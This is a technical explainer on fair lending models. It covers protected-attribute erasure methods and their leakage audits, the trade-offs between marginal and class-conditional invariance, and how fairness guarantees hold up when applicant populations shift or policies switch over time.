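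The test has to use people the attacker has not seen, because an attacker that has a labelled picture of someone can recognise the face and look up the gender. A lender should therefore keep all of a repeat applicant's records on the same side of the train-test split, and exclude from the test anyone whose data it used to fit the eraser. He et al. tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. On the data used for fitting, linear attackers had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. On new faces, linear attackers averaged about 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, and neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

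Attackers can also fail for reasons unrelated to removal. After one method mapped all the faces to nearly the same set of numbers, a neural network trained without rescaling its inputs or weighting the classes assigned every face to the majority gender. Attackers' accuracy also depends on their training data. At one setting of TEMPER, Öztürk and colleagues' own removal method, attackers identified which of four ethnic groups a person belonged to with 36.2% balanced accuracy, where chance is 25%. Training attackers instead on other people from the test dataset raised this to 53.4%. A lender should therefore train its attackers on its own applicants. To measure a balanced accuracy near 50% to within 2.5 percentage points, it would need about 770 test applicants from each group.

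### The adversary used in training

An encoder trained against an adversary learns to defeat that particular adversary. It may do this by deleting the information about the group or by storing it in a form that the adversary no longer uses. The encoder in the previous section that fooled only its own adversary had kept the information in such a form.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested encoders trained with an adversary to remove sensitive attributes. They attacked the encoders with newly trained networks of the same design as that adversary. In one test, the attacking network predicted which of nine age bands a patient belonged to, using features meant for predicting mortality risk. It was right 32.5% of the time with ordinary features and 32.0% after adversarial removal, while always guessing the most common band was right 16.0% of the time.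 For race in photographs of faces, accuracy was 62.2% with ordinary features and 53.3% after removal, against 42.5% for always guessing the most common category. An earlier study had reported much less leakage, but it had tested for leakage with logistic regression, which was weaker than the adversary used in training.

Giving the adversary more weight did not solve the problem, and for the photographs and a set of online reviews, it made the attribute easier to recover. Song and Shmatikov strengthened the attack by training a second model to predict the attribute from the original data, then learning to convert the censored features into that model's features. This raised the attack's accuracy in predicting race from 53.3% to 59.4%.

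In one variant of TEMPER, the classifier used in training predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, while a new neural network reached at least 62.2%. Part of this gap probably arose because training penalised a noisy version of the features, while the new network received them without noise. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* describes a randomised method that hid patients' sex in a single noisy copy of their X-ray features but failed when the audit used repeated copies. A lender that relies on noise has a similar problem when someone applies more than once.

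### Low leakage from useless features

An encoder that gives everyone the same features passes every leakage audit. Two of the earlier methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested brought gender leakage close to chance at their strongest settings, but the system then recognised fewer than 0.1% of genuine matches, compared with 97.6% without removal. The lender should therefore report both how much the transformed features leak and how well they predict repayment.

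An evaluation should also compare the removal method with simply keeping less information. When Öztürk and colleagues reduced the 512 numbers to 22 without using gender labels, the best attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender fell from 96.0% to 58.4%. TEMPER, which also kept 22 numbers, lowered it to 52.2%. More than four fifths of TEMPER's drop came from discarding information without targeting gender.

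### Leakage among people with the same outcome

With base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, even a feature that records only whether someone would repay helps predict their group. Guessing A for every repayer and B for every defaulter is right 60% of the time. A lender that predicts repayment well therefore can't expect an audit of all applicants to fall to 50% accuracy. It can run the audit separately among repayers and among defaulters to test whether the features contain information about group beyond what the outcome provides.

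When repayment rates differ between groups, linear erasure can't pass both audits and keep a linear signal about repayment, as He and colleagues proved. Suppose the rates differ by 0.2, and a feature averages r among repayers and d among defaulters in both groups. Its overall averages in the two groups then differ by 0.2(r − d), which is zero only if r = d, when the feature has no linear signal about repayment.

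In an example with two features, a repayment score averages 1 among repayers and 0 among defaulters in both groups, while a postcode score averages 1 in group A and 0 in group B, whatever the outcome. Across all applicants, group A averages 1 higher on postcode and 0.2 higher on repayment. LEACE deletes that combined direction, leaving only the repayment score minus 0.2 times the postcode score. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a variant by He and colleagues, measures how the features vary with group among repayers and among defaulters, and deletes only those directions. In this example, it deletes postcode and leaves the repayment score unchanged.

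| Average of the remaining score | LEACE, group A | LEACE, group B | TC-LEACE, group A | TC-LEACE, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Defaulters | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

After LEACE, good borrowers from group A score 0.2 lower on average than good borrowers from group B, so the score still predicts group among people with the same outcome. This gap also puts good borrowers from group A at a disadvantage when both groups face the same cut-off.

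TC-LEACE deletes at most two directions when there are two groups and two outcomes. Once the lender has fitted it, the same formula works for new applicants whose group and outcome the lender doesn't know.

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays. The outcome was a collapsed lung, and the attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The lung had collapsed in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without, a much wider gap than the lender's.

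| AUC | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model predicting a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural network predicting a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attacker detecting a tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker detecting a tube, patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

An audit of all patients together would make TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, although both leaked about equally among patients with the same diagnosis. The same audit could also make LEACE look safe, because an attacker who knew only the diagnosis would score 0.886. Neither method stopped nonlinear attackers. For linear models, TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused, which matters for a lender using a linear bandit method such as LinUCB.

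The benefit would be smaller for the lender because its base-rate gap is smaller. Among the celebrity attributes, the 28 most strongly associated pairs had an average gap of 0.23. For these pairs, LEACE lowered the AUC of linear models by 0.03 to 0.04 when they compared people from different groups, and TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of this loss. TC-LEACE had no advantage where the association was weak, and its improvement over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

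Auditing repayers and defaulters separately also requires repayment outcomes, which the lender doesn't observe for applicants it refused. To test 770 repayers and 770 defaulters from each group, it would have to accept about 3,850 applicants without screening them, assuming equal numbers from both groups. The lender would lose about $580,000 under the profits and losses assumed in the earlier experiment on capped exploration.

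### What invariance guarantees about decisions

Marginal invariance means that the transformed features z have the same distribution in every group. A policy that sees only z accepts someone with probability π(accept | z), whichever group they belong to. For group A,

acceptance rate = Σ P(z | A) × π(accept | z)

where the sum runs over all values of z. Under marginal invariance, P(z | A) = P(z | B) for every z, so replacing A with B leaves the sum unchanged. Both groups have the same acceptance rate, which is demographic parity.

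Class-conditional invariance means that z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. Among people who would repay, the sum becomes

true positive rate = Σ P(z | A, repay) × π(accept | z)

and again replacing A with B changes nothing. The same argument for defaulters gives equal false positive rates, so the policy satisfies equalized odds.

Both guarantees hold for every policy that uses only z, including policies the lender hasn't learned yet. They fail if the policy also uses the group, for example to set a different cut-off for each one. The reverse implications don't hold, because a particular cut-off can give equal rates even when the distributions differ. A lender with only one policy to make fair therefore doesn't need strict invariance.

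Suppose an encoder gives each applicant a code of 0 or 1, and the lender accepts everyone with a 1. In both groups, the first design gives a 1 to 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters. To achieve marginal invariance, a second design randomly changes some of group A's 1s to 0s and some of group B's 0s to 1s.

| | Class-conditional, group A | Class-conditional, group B | Marginal, group A | Marginal, group B |
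|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants accepted | 56% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Repayers accepted | 80% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Defaulters accepted | 20% | 20% | 18% | 29% |
| Errors per 100 applicants | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |

The first design fails an audit of all applicants, since someone who guesses group A for every 1 and group B for every 0 is right 56% of the time, but it treats equally good borrowers equally. The second design passes the audit and satisfies parity, but a good borrower from group A has a lower chance of a loan than one from group B, and the lender makes more mistakes in both groups.

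Class-conditional invariance generally conflicts with calibration within each group when base rates differ. It also hides differences among people with the same outcome. For example, if most good borrowers in group A pay early and most in group B pay just in time, aligning the two sets gives early payers in group A the same features as last-minute payers in group B.

### The minimum number of errors under parity

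As the first section's example showed, parity forces errors even on a lender with perfect information, because it must accept the same share q of both groups. Within a group whose base rate is b, q equals b minus the share of applicants who are wrongly refused repayers plus the share who are wrongly accepted defaulters. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it can't be smaller than the distance between q and b. For the lender with base rates of 0.60 and 0.40,

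error in A + error in B ≥ |q − 0.60| + |q − 0.40| ≥ 0.20

The last step holds because the distances from q to 0.60 and from q to 0.40 always add up to at least 0.20. With 100 applicants from each group, that gives the minimum of 20 errors in that example. If the lender tolerates a gap of 0.10 between acceptance rates, the minimum falls to 10.

The bound is less informative about an imperfect lender. The first design in the table already makes 40 errors, twice the minimum, so the bound alone doesn't show that parity would increase this lender's errors. The second design makes about 49 because the lender has only a crude code, and better features might let it reach parity with fewer errors.

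### Seven prediction tasks

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (September 2026), Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two tasks using chest X-rays. They trained 1,860 models, 1,800 of them on tabular data. They removed the attribute with the fair normalizing flows described in the previous section, either across whole groups or within outcome classes.

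The table shows their results after they deleted half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. In the Adult dataset, for example, 6% of women and 31% of men had incomes above $50,000 after the deletion. Each cell gives the AUC for the task, the gap in positive prediction rates (the parity gap) and the equalized-odds gap, averaged over three runs.

| Task | No removal | Marginal | Class-conditional |
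|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income | 0.89, 0.40, 0.28 | 0.79, 0.04, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.17, 0.08 |
| Dutch census, occupation | 0.90, 0.30, 0.05 | 0.71, 0.01, 0.31 | 0.89, 0.27, 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.43, 0.20 | 0.67, 0.05, 0.28 | 0.85, 0.40, 0.28 |
| Taiwan, credit default | 0.75, 0.07, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.01, 0.14 | 0.75, 0.04, 0.01 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 0.71, 0.21, 0.15 | 0.64, 0.02, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.10, 0.04 |
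| X-ray, edema | 0.84, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.83, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.83, 0.05, 0.02 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.85, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.84, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.04, 0.01 |

On the Adult dataset, marginal invariance cut the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04, but AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40. Class-conditional invariance kept AUC at 0.86 and reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.08. The pattern was similar on the Taiwanese credit data, the task closest to the lender's.

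Marginal removal also shifted the leakage to differences among people with the same outcome. On Adult, newly trained classifiers could predict sex with an AUC of only 0.58 across everyone, but 0.85 among people with the same outcome. On the Dutch data, the model overestimated women's average chance of a high-level job by 22 percentage points with marginal removal, compared with 12 points without it. A lender with this problem would overestimate repayment in the group with the lower repayment rate and make more bad loans to that group.

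Class-conditional removal did not help on Communities and Crime, where the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Parikh and colleagues point to the small sample, which had fewer than 80 cases in one class. The gap had a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs, so this result is weak evidence about whether removal helps or hurts.

The harm from marginal removal also depends on the cut-off. The table uses the cut-off that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data, which was about 0.2 on Adult. At a cut-off of 0.5, the equalized-odds gap on Adult was 0.39 without removal and 0.06 with marginal removal, because the model with marginal removal predicted a high income for hardly anyone. At 0.5, marginal removal widened the gap on only one of the five tabular datasets, the Dutch census. Even at the table's cut-offs, it narrowed the gap on COMPAS and both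 X-ray tasks.

The paper reports inconsistent results for class-conditional removal on Adult. The average equalized-odds gap is given as 0.08, but an appendix lists individual runs of the same method with gaps of 0.41 to 0.48. In those runs, newly trained classifiers could still predict sex within outcome classes with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.55 in the main results. The listed runs may come from models whose alignment had failed, in which case the theory doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Even so, the size of the benefit on Adult needs confirming.

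### Why earlier studies found benefits

Other researchers are more optimistic about hiding protected attributes. Paul and colleagues write that suppressing them leads to fairness, but their evidence is about predictions for new mouse data rather than error rates in groups of people. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* and later studies reported fairer predictions after adversarial training. Part of the disagreement is about which fairness criterion to use, because marginal removal does reduce parity gaps.

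Improving one error rate can also make another worse. Before removal, the face-recognition system in Öztürk and colleagues' study wrongly matched two different women about 1.8 times as often as two different men. After TEMPER removed most of the information about gender, the ratio was about 1.1. But the system also failed more often to match images of the same person, with the rate of missed matches rising from 2.3% overall to 7.8% for women and 4.5% for men.

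Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had not removed the attribute. When they applied adversarial training to X-rays, newly trained classifiers could still predict sex with an AUC of about 0.95, yet the equalized-odds gap for edema was only 0.03. They think ordinary models encode more about sex than the task requires, and that removing some of the excess helps. Gaps can also shrink because a model gets worse at its task.

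Their results at different strengths support the idea that partial removal can work better than full removal. For edema, the equalized-odds gap was 0.10 without removal, 0.02 with marginal removal at medium strength and 0.05 at high strength. For an enlarged heart, the corresponding gaps were 0.09, 0.01 and 0.05. When base rates differ, equal error rates require somewhat unequal rates of positive predictions, so medium strength probably left about the right difference between groups in those rates, while high strength removed too much of it. Parikh and colleagues did not rerun the earlier studies, so their explanation of those results remains a hypothesis. Still, a lender that wants equal error rates has good reason to choose the strength of removal by measuring those rates rather than by minimizing leakage.

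## Predicting whether a guarantee survives a changed population

A lender tests its policy for fairness on one population, but its applicants will change if it opens in another state or a recession begins. If the policy stays fixed, the lender can often predict which fairness guarantees will still hold, provided it knows something about how the new population differs from the old one.

### A recession in one group

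Suppose that in both groups, half the people would repay, and the lender accepts 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. It then accepts 50% of each group, so the policy meets both equalized odds and demographic parity. A recession hits the industry where most of group B works, and only 30% of that group would now repay. If the features of the group's repayers and defaulters are distributed as before, the acceptance rate in group B falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

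| | Both groups before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Share of accepted who repay | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Equalized odds still holds, but parity now fails by 0.12 and predictive parity by 0.17.

Asiaee and Aryan prove that error rates never change under this kind of shift. A policy decides based on features, so if the features of group B's repayers have the same distribution as before, the policy accepts the same share of them. The same is true of defaulters.

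A useful policy satisfies parity both before and after the shift only by coincidence, because the change in base rate multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates has to be the same in both groups. Changing both base rates by the same proportion isn't enough in general, although a remark in the paper suggests it is. Suppose the true and false positive rates are 0.8 and 0.2 in group A but 0.9 and 0.1 in group B. With base rates of 0.5, the lender accepts half of each group. If both base rates fall to 0.3, it accepts 38% of group A and 34% of group B.

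Even when equalized odds still holds, the lender may not want to keep the policy. If the lender gains half a unit on a repaid loan and loses half a unit on a default, its average profit on a loan to group B drops from 0.30 to 0.13. It then has a reason to raise the cut-off for that group, which would violate equalized odds.

### Why the base rate fell

The result depends on people with the same outcome keeping the same mix of features within each group. Suppose instead that the recession begins after people have applied. Firms close without warning, and two in five of the people in group B who would have repaid no longer can, regardless of what was in their applications. Group B's base rate again falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

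This time the applications haven't changed, so the lender still accepts 50 of every 100 people in group B. Of the 40 accepted applicants who would have repaid before the recession, 24 still do, and of the 10 refused applicants who would have repaid, 6 still would. The true positive rate is 24/30, or 0.80 as before. But there are now 70 defaulters, of whom the lender accepts 26, so the false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.37. Parity holds and equalized odds fails, the reverse of the first case. Equal opportunity holds only because the recession reduced repayment by the same proportion among accepted and refused borrowers.

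The lender therefore needs to know both why the base rate fell and by how much. The table shows which criteria continue to hold under each kind of shift, where "fixed" means fixed within each group.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Everything else | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Base rates | Features of people with the same outcome | Can fail | Holds | Can fail |
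| Mix of features | Chance of repayment for given features | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Chance of repayment for given features | Mix of features | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| Features of people with the same outcome | Base rates | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

The lender can rule out some of these explanations by running its policy on new applications. If the policy would accept 38% of group B, the mix of features has changed. If it would still accept 50%, the relation between features and repayment may have changed anyway.

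### Correcting for new base rates

Asiaee and Aryan also offer a correction for lenders committed to parity. It requires the features and group membership of new applicants, but not their outcomes.

The lender first estimates each group's new base rate. It knows the two error rates from old records and the acceptance rate from new applications, so for group B it can calculate

new base rate = (0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30

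The lender then adjusts each applicant's score. When group B's base rate was 0.50, an applicant from that group with an estimated 0.70 chance of repaying had odds of 7 to 3. At a base rate of 0.30, the group's own odds change from even to 3 to 7. Multiplying the applicant's old odds by the group's new odds gives 1 to 1, or a chance of 0.50. Finally, the lender sets a separate cut-off for each group so that both have the same acceptance rate. It tries several shared rates and picks the one with the lowest estimated error, calculated from the base rates and the old error rates.

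On simulated data, the correction reduced the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.0%. But it raised the equalized-odds gap, here the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, from 0.029 to about 0.15. Without the correction, the lender's policy would have lost parity but kept its error rates nearly equal across groups.

Adjusting the scores had little effect on parity. A simpler method that only reset the cut-offs had a gap of 0.023. This makes sense because the adjustment doesn't change how people rank within a group, and that ranking determines whom the lender accepts at a given acceptance rate. The adjusted scores are more useful for deciding how many people to accept.

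About 500 new applicants per group were enough to bring the gap below 0.05. On Adult census records, resampled to change the base rates, the correction cut the gap from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The paper reports results only for data constructed to satisfy its assumption, so they don't show what happens when the assumption is false. For the sudden closures, the formula would give (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.50. The lender would conclude that nothing had changed, even though repayment among the people it accepts in group B fell from 80% to 48%.

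### Bounding the worst case

A lender that can't predict a shift may still be willing to assume a limit on its size. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how large a violation such a limit allows. If only base rates change, their bound for two groups is

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + Σ B × |true positive rate − false positive rate|

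where the sum runs over the groups and B is the most that a group's base rate could rise or fall.

In the lender's case, if only group B's base rate can change, and by at most 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, which equals the gap in the first example. If both base rates can change by 0.2, the bound is 0.24. The gap would reach 0.24 if group A's base rate rose to 0.7 while group B's fell to 0.3. If both fell by 0.2, there would be no gap, but the bound would still be 0.24 because it ignores the direction of the changes.

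The bound also shows that the more accurate a policy is, the more its acceptance rates change when base rates change. If a lender approves exactly the applicants who would repay, its acceptance rates change by as much as the base rates do, whereas approving applicants at random leaves acceptance rates unchanged.

When the mix of features changes, the bound on the parity gap is

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + Σ √(β(1 − β) × V)

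Here β is a group's old acceptance rate, and V measures how unevenly the mix has changed. To calculate V, the lender divides the new frequency of each set of features by the old one and takes the variance of these ratios in the old population. Suppose group B used to be half salaried and half freelance, and is now 70% freelance. The ratios are 1.4 for freelancers and 0.6 for salaried workers, so V is 0.16. If β is 0.5, the acceptance rate in group B can change by at most √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.20.

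A policy that accepts every salaried applicant and no freelancers would reach this bound, as its acceptance rate would fall from 50% to 30%. But if the lender accepts 60% of salaried applicants and 40% of freelancers, the rate falls only to 46%, and the bound is five times the actual fall. The bound depends on the size of the shift and the overall acceptance rate, but does not account for which applicants the policy favours.

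For equal opportunity, the lender needs a range for each group's true positive rate. If the rate could be between 0.75 and 0.85 in group A and between 0.60 and 0.82 in group B, the gap could be as large as 0.25. Narrow ranges are hard to justify without outcomes from the new population.

Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on about 1.6 million American census records from all fifty states, collected from 2014 to 2018. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. A statistical test suggested that states differed mainly in features such as race and working hours, whereas within each state mainly incomes changed between 2014 and 2018. They therefore used the bound for changes in features when moving a policy between states, and the bound for changes in base rates when reusing a 2014 policy in 2018.

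Over time, the bound always exceeded the actual change in the parity gap but was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the parity bound was useful only for some cut-offs. The success over time is weaker evidence for the underlying assumption than it seems, because ordinary wage growth lifts people over a fixed $50,000 line without changing their age, education or occupation. This changes the relation between features and outcomes but not a fixed policy's acceptance rates, so any bound on the gap would look safe.

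Real shifts also combine these changes. A recession might alter both who applies and how many repay. The lender can't simply add the two bounds, because the second bound would have to start from an intermediate population the lender has never observed.

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on a model's average loss. The bound holds for every population that has equal base rates in all groups and lies within a chosen distance of the training population, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual conflicts between fairness criteria disappear in such populations. If the training population has two equally large groups with base rates of 0.60 and 0.40, the nearest population with equal base rates is about 0.07 away, so the method can't certify anything at a smaller distance. The bound also doesn't cover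 a new population whose base rates remain unequal.

### Certificates for a changed mix of applicants

Giguere and colleagues add a high-probability guarantee. Like RobinHood, their algorithm, Shifty, searches for a policy on one part of the records and tests it on the rest, but its test applies to the population the lender expects to serve.

If only the sizes of groups A and B change, no such test is necessary, because each group's rates stay the same. The certificate matters when the population changes in some other way. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers in both urban and rural areas. The lender accepts 60% of urban men, 40% of rural men, and 50% of women in both areas. When half of all applicants are rural, it accepts 50% of each sex. If the lender expands and 80% of its applicants are rural, the rate for men falls to 44% while the rate for women stays at 50%, a gap of 0.06.

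A lender that knows the new share in advance can reweight its old records, counting each rural record 1.6 times and each urban record 0.4 times, and then calculate an upper confidence bound on the gap as usual. Uneven weights add noise, so 1,000 records carry about as much information as 735 unweighted ones. If the lender knows only that the rural share will be between 30% and 80%, Shifty finds the worst mix in that range. Here the worst mix is 80% rural, so the allowed gap has to exceed 0.06 by enough to cover sampling error.

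The certificate assumes that rural and urban applicants in the new population each resemble their counterparts in the records. Like other weighted estimates, it can't cover types of applicant that are missing from the records.

*[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, a reproduction study by Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, reports the original paper's claim that Shifty's guarantees do not reduce performance once there is enough training data. The experiment on American states described below suggests that this can require a lot of data.

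### Training for consistent answers

The methods so far predict what will happen to a policy or test it. The lender can also train a policy so that its fairness depends less on who applies.

*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a policy can look fair because the people it treats unfairly are rare. Suppose the gap in true positive rates between two groups is zero among salaried applicants and 0.20 among freelancers, and freelancers make up 10% of the good borrowers in each group. The overall gap is 0.02. If freelancers become 90% of the good borrowers in each group, the gap rises to 0.18.

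One remedy is to make the policy fair within each type of applicant. The policy then stays fair when the proportions change, as long as each type is equally common among both groups' good borrowers. If freelancers are more common among group B's good borrowers, and the lender accepts a smaller share of good freelancers than of good salaried applicants, a gap between the groups remains despite fair treatment within each type. The remedy also fails when the new population contains a type the lender has never seen, a case that An and colleagues find much harder.

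The method requires old records with outcomes and new records with only features and group membership. In each round of training, the current model labels the new and old cases it is confident about. It then learns to give the same label after a random change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as cropping a photograph, a technique called consistency regularisation. The fair version measures inconsistency separately for each combination of group and predicted outcome, and gives more weight to combinations in which the model is confident about few cases. The model also undergoes adversarial training on the old records to keep it fair on them. Unlike attribute removal, which makes features look alike across groups, this method keeps predictions the same when irrelevant details change.

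The theory assumes small changes can link the old cases in each group to the new ones, so correct labels can spread along these links. It also assumes the labels come from a separate teacher model that is already reasonably fair on both populations. If the teacher's error rates differ by at most 0.05 between combinations of group and outcome, the trained model disagrees with it in at most 10% of cases, and small changes alter at most 2% of predictions, the bound on unfairness can be about 0.15. No such teacher is available in practice, so the algorithm uses the model from the previous round instead, and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

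In the main experiment, models learned to predict gender from one collection of face photographs and were then tested on another. The fairness groups were racial, and the gap is the average difference in accuracy between these groups for people of the same gender.

| Method | Accuracy on new photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fair training on the old photographs only | 74.4% | 9.8 points |
| Ordinary consistency added | 83.9% | 9.3 points |
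| Fair consistency added | 85.5% | 5.7 points |

On the old photographs, the first method had an accuracy of 93.2% and a gap of only 2.4 points, so it lost much of its fairness on the new photographs. Ordinary consistency restored accuracy but not fairness, because it helped some groups more than others.

An and colleagues also trained a model on Californian census records to predict incomes in the other states. Fairness improved in most states and accuracy improved slightly. They acknowledge that the method is more limited on tabular data, where the only irrelevant change they could make was to perturb values at random. A lender would face the same difficulty, because raising an applicant's income or changing their postcode may well change their chance of repaying, whereas cropping a photograph doesn't change the face in it.

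### Keeping the acceptance rate steady

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness as stability when the mix of groups changes. If the lender accepts 50% of group A and 38% of group B, its overall acceptance rate is 44% when the groups are equally large, and about 40% when group B makes up 80% of applicants. The overall rate stays constant for every mix only if both groups have the same rate, the condition called demographic parity. Moving from a population entirely of group A to one entirely of group B changes the overall rate by the parity gap. By the same argument, equal opportunity keeps the overall true positive rate constant when the mix of groups among good borrowers changes.

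This adds no new protection for the parity gap, because a change in group sizes doesn't affect it anyway. What is new is control over the overall acceptance rate. The method penalises

average of (acceptance rate − t)²

over a range of possible group mixes, where t is a target that the lender picks. This average equals the variance of the rate across mixes, which is small when parity nearly holds, plus the squared distance between the average rate and t. A lender with money for a fixed number of loans would value this control. In a recession, however, keeping the acceptance rate steady means making more bad loans.

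The algorithm trains 30 simple models on the same records, reweighting the records for each model to represent a different group mix. It then takes a weighted average of their predictions, choosing each model's weight to keep the error small and the penalty below a limit. It uses the protected attribute only during training, so the lender doesn't need it for new applicants.

Taturyan and colleagues trained this method and several others on data from 80,000 Californians and tested them on 11 other states, where white people made up 68% to 95% of residents. The task was again to predict high incomes, and the groups were racial. Every method with a fairness setting aimed for a gap of at most 0.01. The last column shows, for the worst state, how far the share of people predicted to have high incomes was from the target.

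| Method, under demographic parity | Accuracy | Parity gap | Largest distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Constraint during training | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Adjustment after training | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Taturyan and colleagues | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 |

Shifty, the method of Giguere and colleagues, was the only one whose average gap stayed within 0.01, but its accuracy was ten percentage points below that of the unconstrained model. Under equal opportunity, its gap was 0.003 and its accuracy was 0.640. It probably predicted low incomes for almost everyone, which would explain both the small gaps and the large distance from the target. RobinHood did something similar on the drug-use data discussed earlier. The last column is not a fair test of Shifty, because Shifty isn't designed to reach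 a target rate. The loss of accuracy is more informative, although the tolerance was very strict and the experiment used the version of Shifty for an unknown mix.

The stability method stayed closest to its target and was the most accurate, but its gap was still about five times the limit. Ignoring sampling error, its theory bounds the distance from the target at about 0.007 for any racial mix in the range it was trained for, but the worst state was 0.015 away. The states also differ from California in jobs, wages and the people within each group, and the theory covers none of those differences. On the smaller Adult dataset, the method lost more accuracy than the other methods when it enforced parity strictly.

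### What the lender has to know in advance

| Approach | Required knowledge of the new population | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the shift | Which relations stay fixed | None, so a wrong diagnosis gives no protection |
| Correcting for base rates | The same, plus new applicants' features and groups | Allows only for sampling error |
| Chen and colleagues' bounds | The kind of shift and a limit on its size | Often well above the actual change |
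| Shifty | The new mix of one attribute, or a range for it | High, and it may return no policy |
| Fair consistency | New applicants' features and groups, and which changes are irrelevant | No guarantee for the practical algorithm |
| Distributional stability | A range for the mix of groups | Little, and only for changes in that mix |

For demographic parity, most bounds and certificates become unnecessary once applications arrive, because the lender can measure the gap directly. With 1,000 new applicants from each group, it could measure the gap of 0.12 in the first example to within about 0.04, whatever caused the gap. Bounds and certificates are therefore most useful before the lender enters a new market, when it can still decide to stay out. Even a loose bound is worth calculating, because a lender that tolerates a gap of 0.10 needs no better estimate if the bound shows a worst case of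 0.06.

For equal opportunity, the lender can assume that repayers still look the same as before. This requires no new data and may be reasonable for a mild recession, but the lender's only direct check is to make some loans without screening. If half of group A and 30% of group B would repay, about 200 such loans to group A and 333 to group B would produce roughly 100 repayers in each group. Once those loans have ended, the lender could measure the gap in true positive rates to within about 0.11.

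## Keeping decisions fair while the population keeps changing

The previous section dealt with a fixed policy and a single change. A lender that keeps learning while the economy changes may have to switch policies, and switching can create a gap between groups that none of the policies would produce on its own.

### Fair rules that become unfair in sequence

In *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice*, Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) study a learner that chooses which of several existing rules to follow for each new applicant. Every rule satisfies equalized odds. The goal is low regret against the best single rule. An adversary may choose the outcomes, so a guarantee would have to hold for every possible sequence of outcomes.

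The first example has two rules and one change in the population. Suppose 200 people from each group apply in each half of the year. In group A, half the applicants would repay in both periods. In group B, nobody would repay in the first half, perhaps because of a long strike, and everybody would repay in the second. One rule refuses everyone, and the other is wrong about slightly more than a quarter of people in each group, both among those who would repay and among those who would not.

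| Mistakes | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing everyone | 100 | 300 |
| The other rule | just over 100 | just over 100 |

A lender with low regret has to refuse nearly everyone in the first half of the year, because the strike might continue, and then switch. By the end of the year it has refused 125 of the 200 good borrowers in group A, all 100 from the first half and 25 from the second. All 200 good borrowers in group B applied in the second half, and it has refused 50 of them. The false negative rate, or share of good borrowers refused, is 62.5% in group A and 25% in group B, even though both rules treat the groups equally and the groups have the same size and the same number of good borrowers over the year. Blum and colleagues prove that every low-regret learner that ignores group membership can be forced into a gap close to this one.

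The problem remains even if the learner uses group membership. If one group makes up less than 49% of applicants, an adversary can arrange for its members to be good borrowers only when the learner is almost certain to refuse them. With a minority of 20%, this forces a gap of about 0.36. This adversary is less realistic than a strike, because people's ability to repay would have to depend on the lender's current plans.

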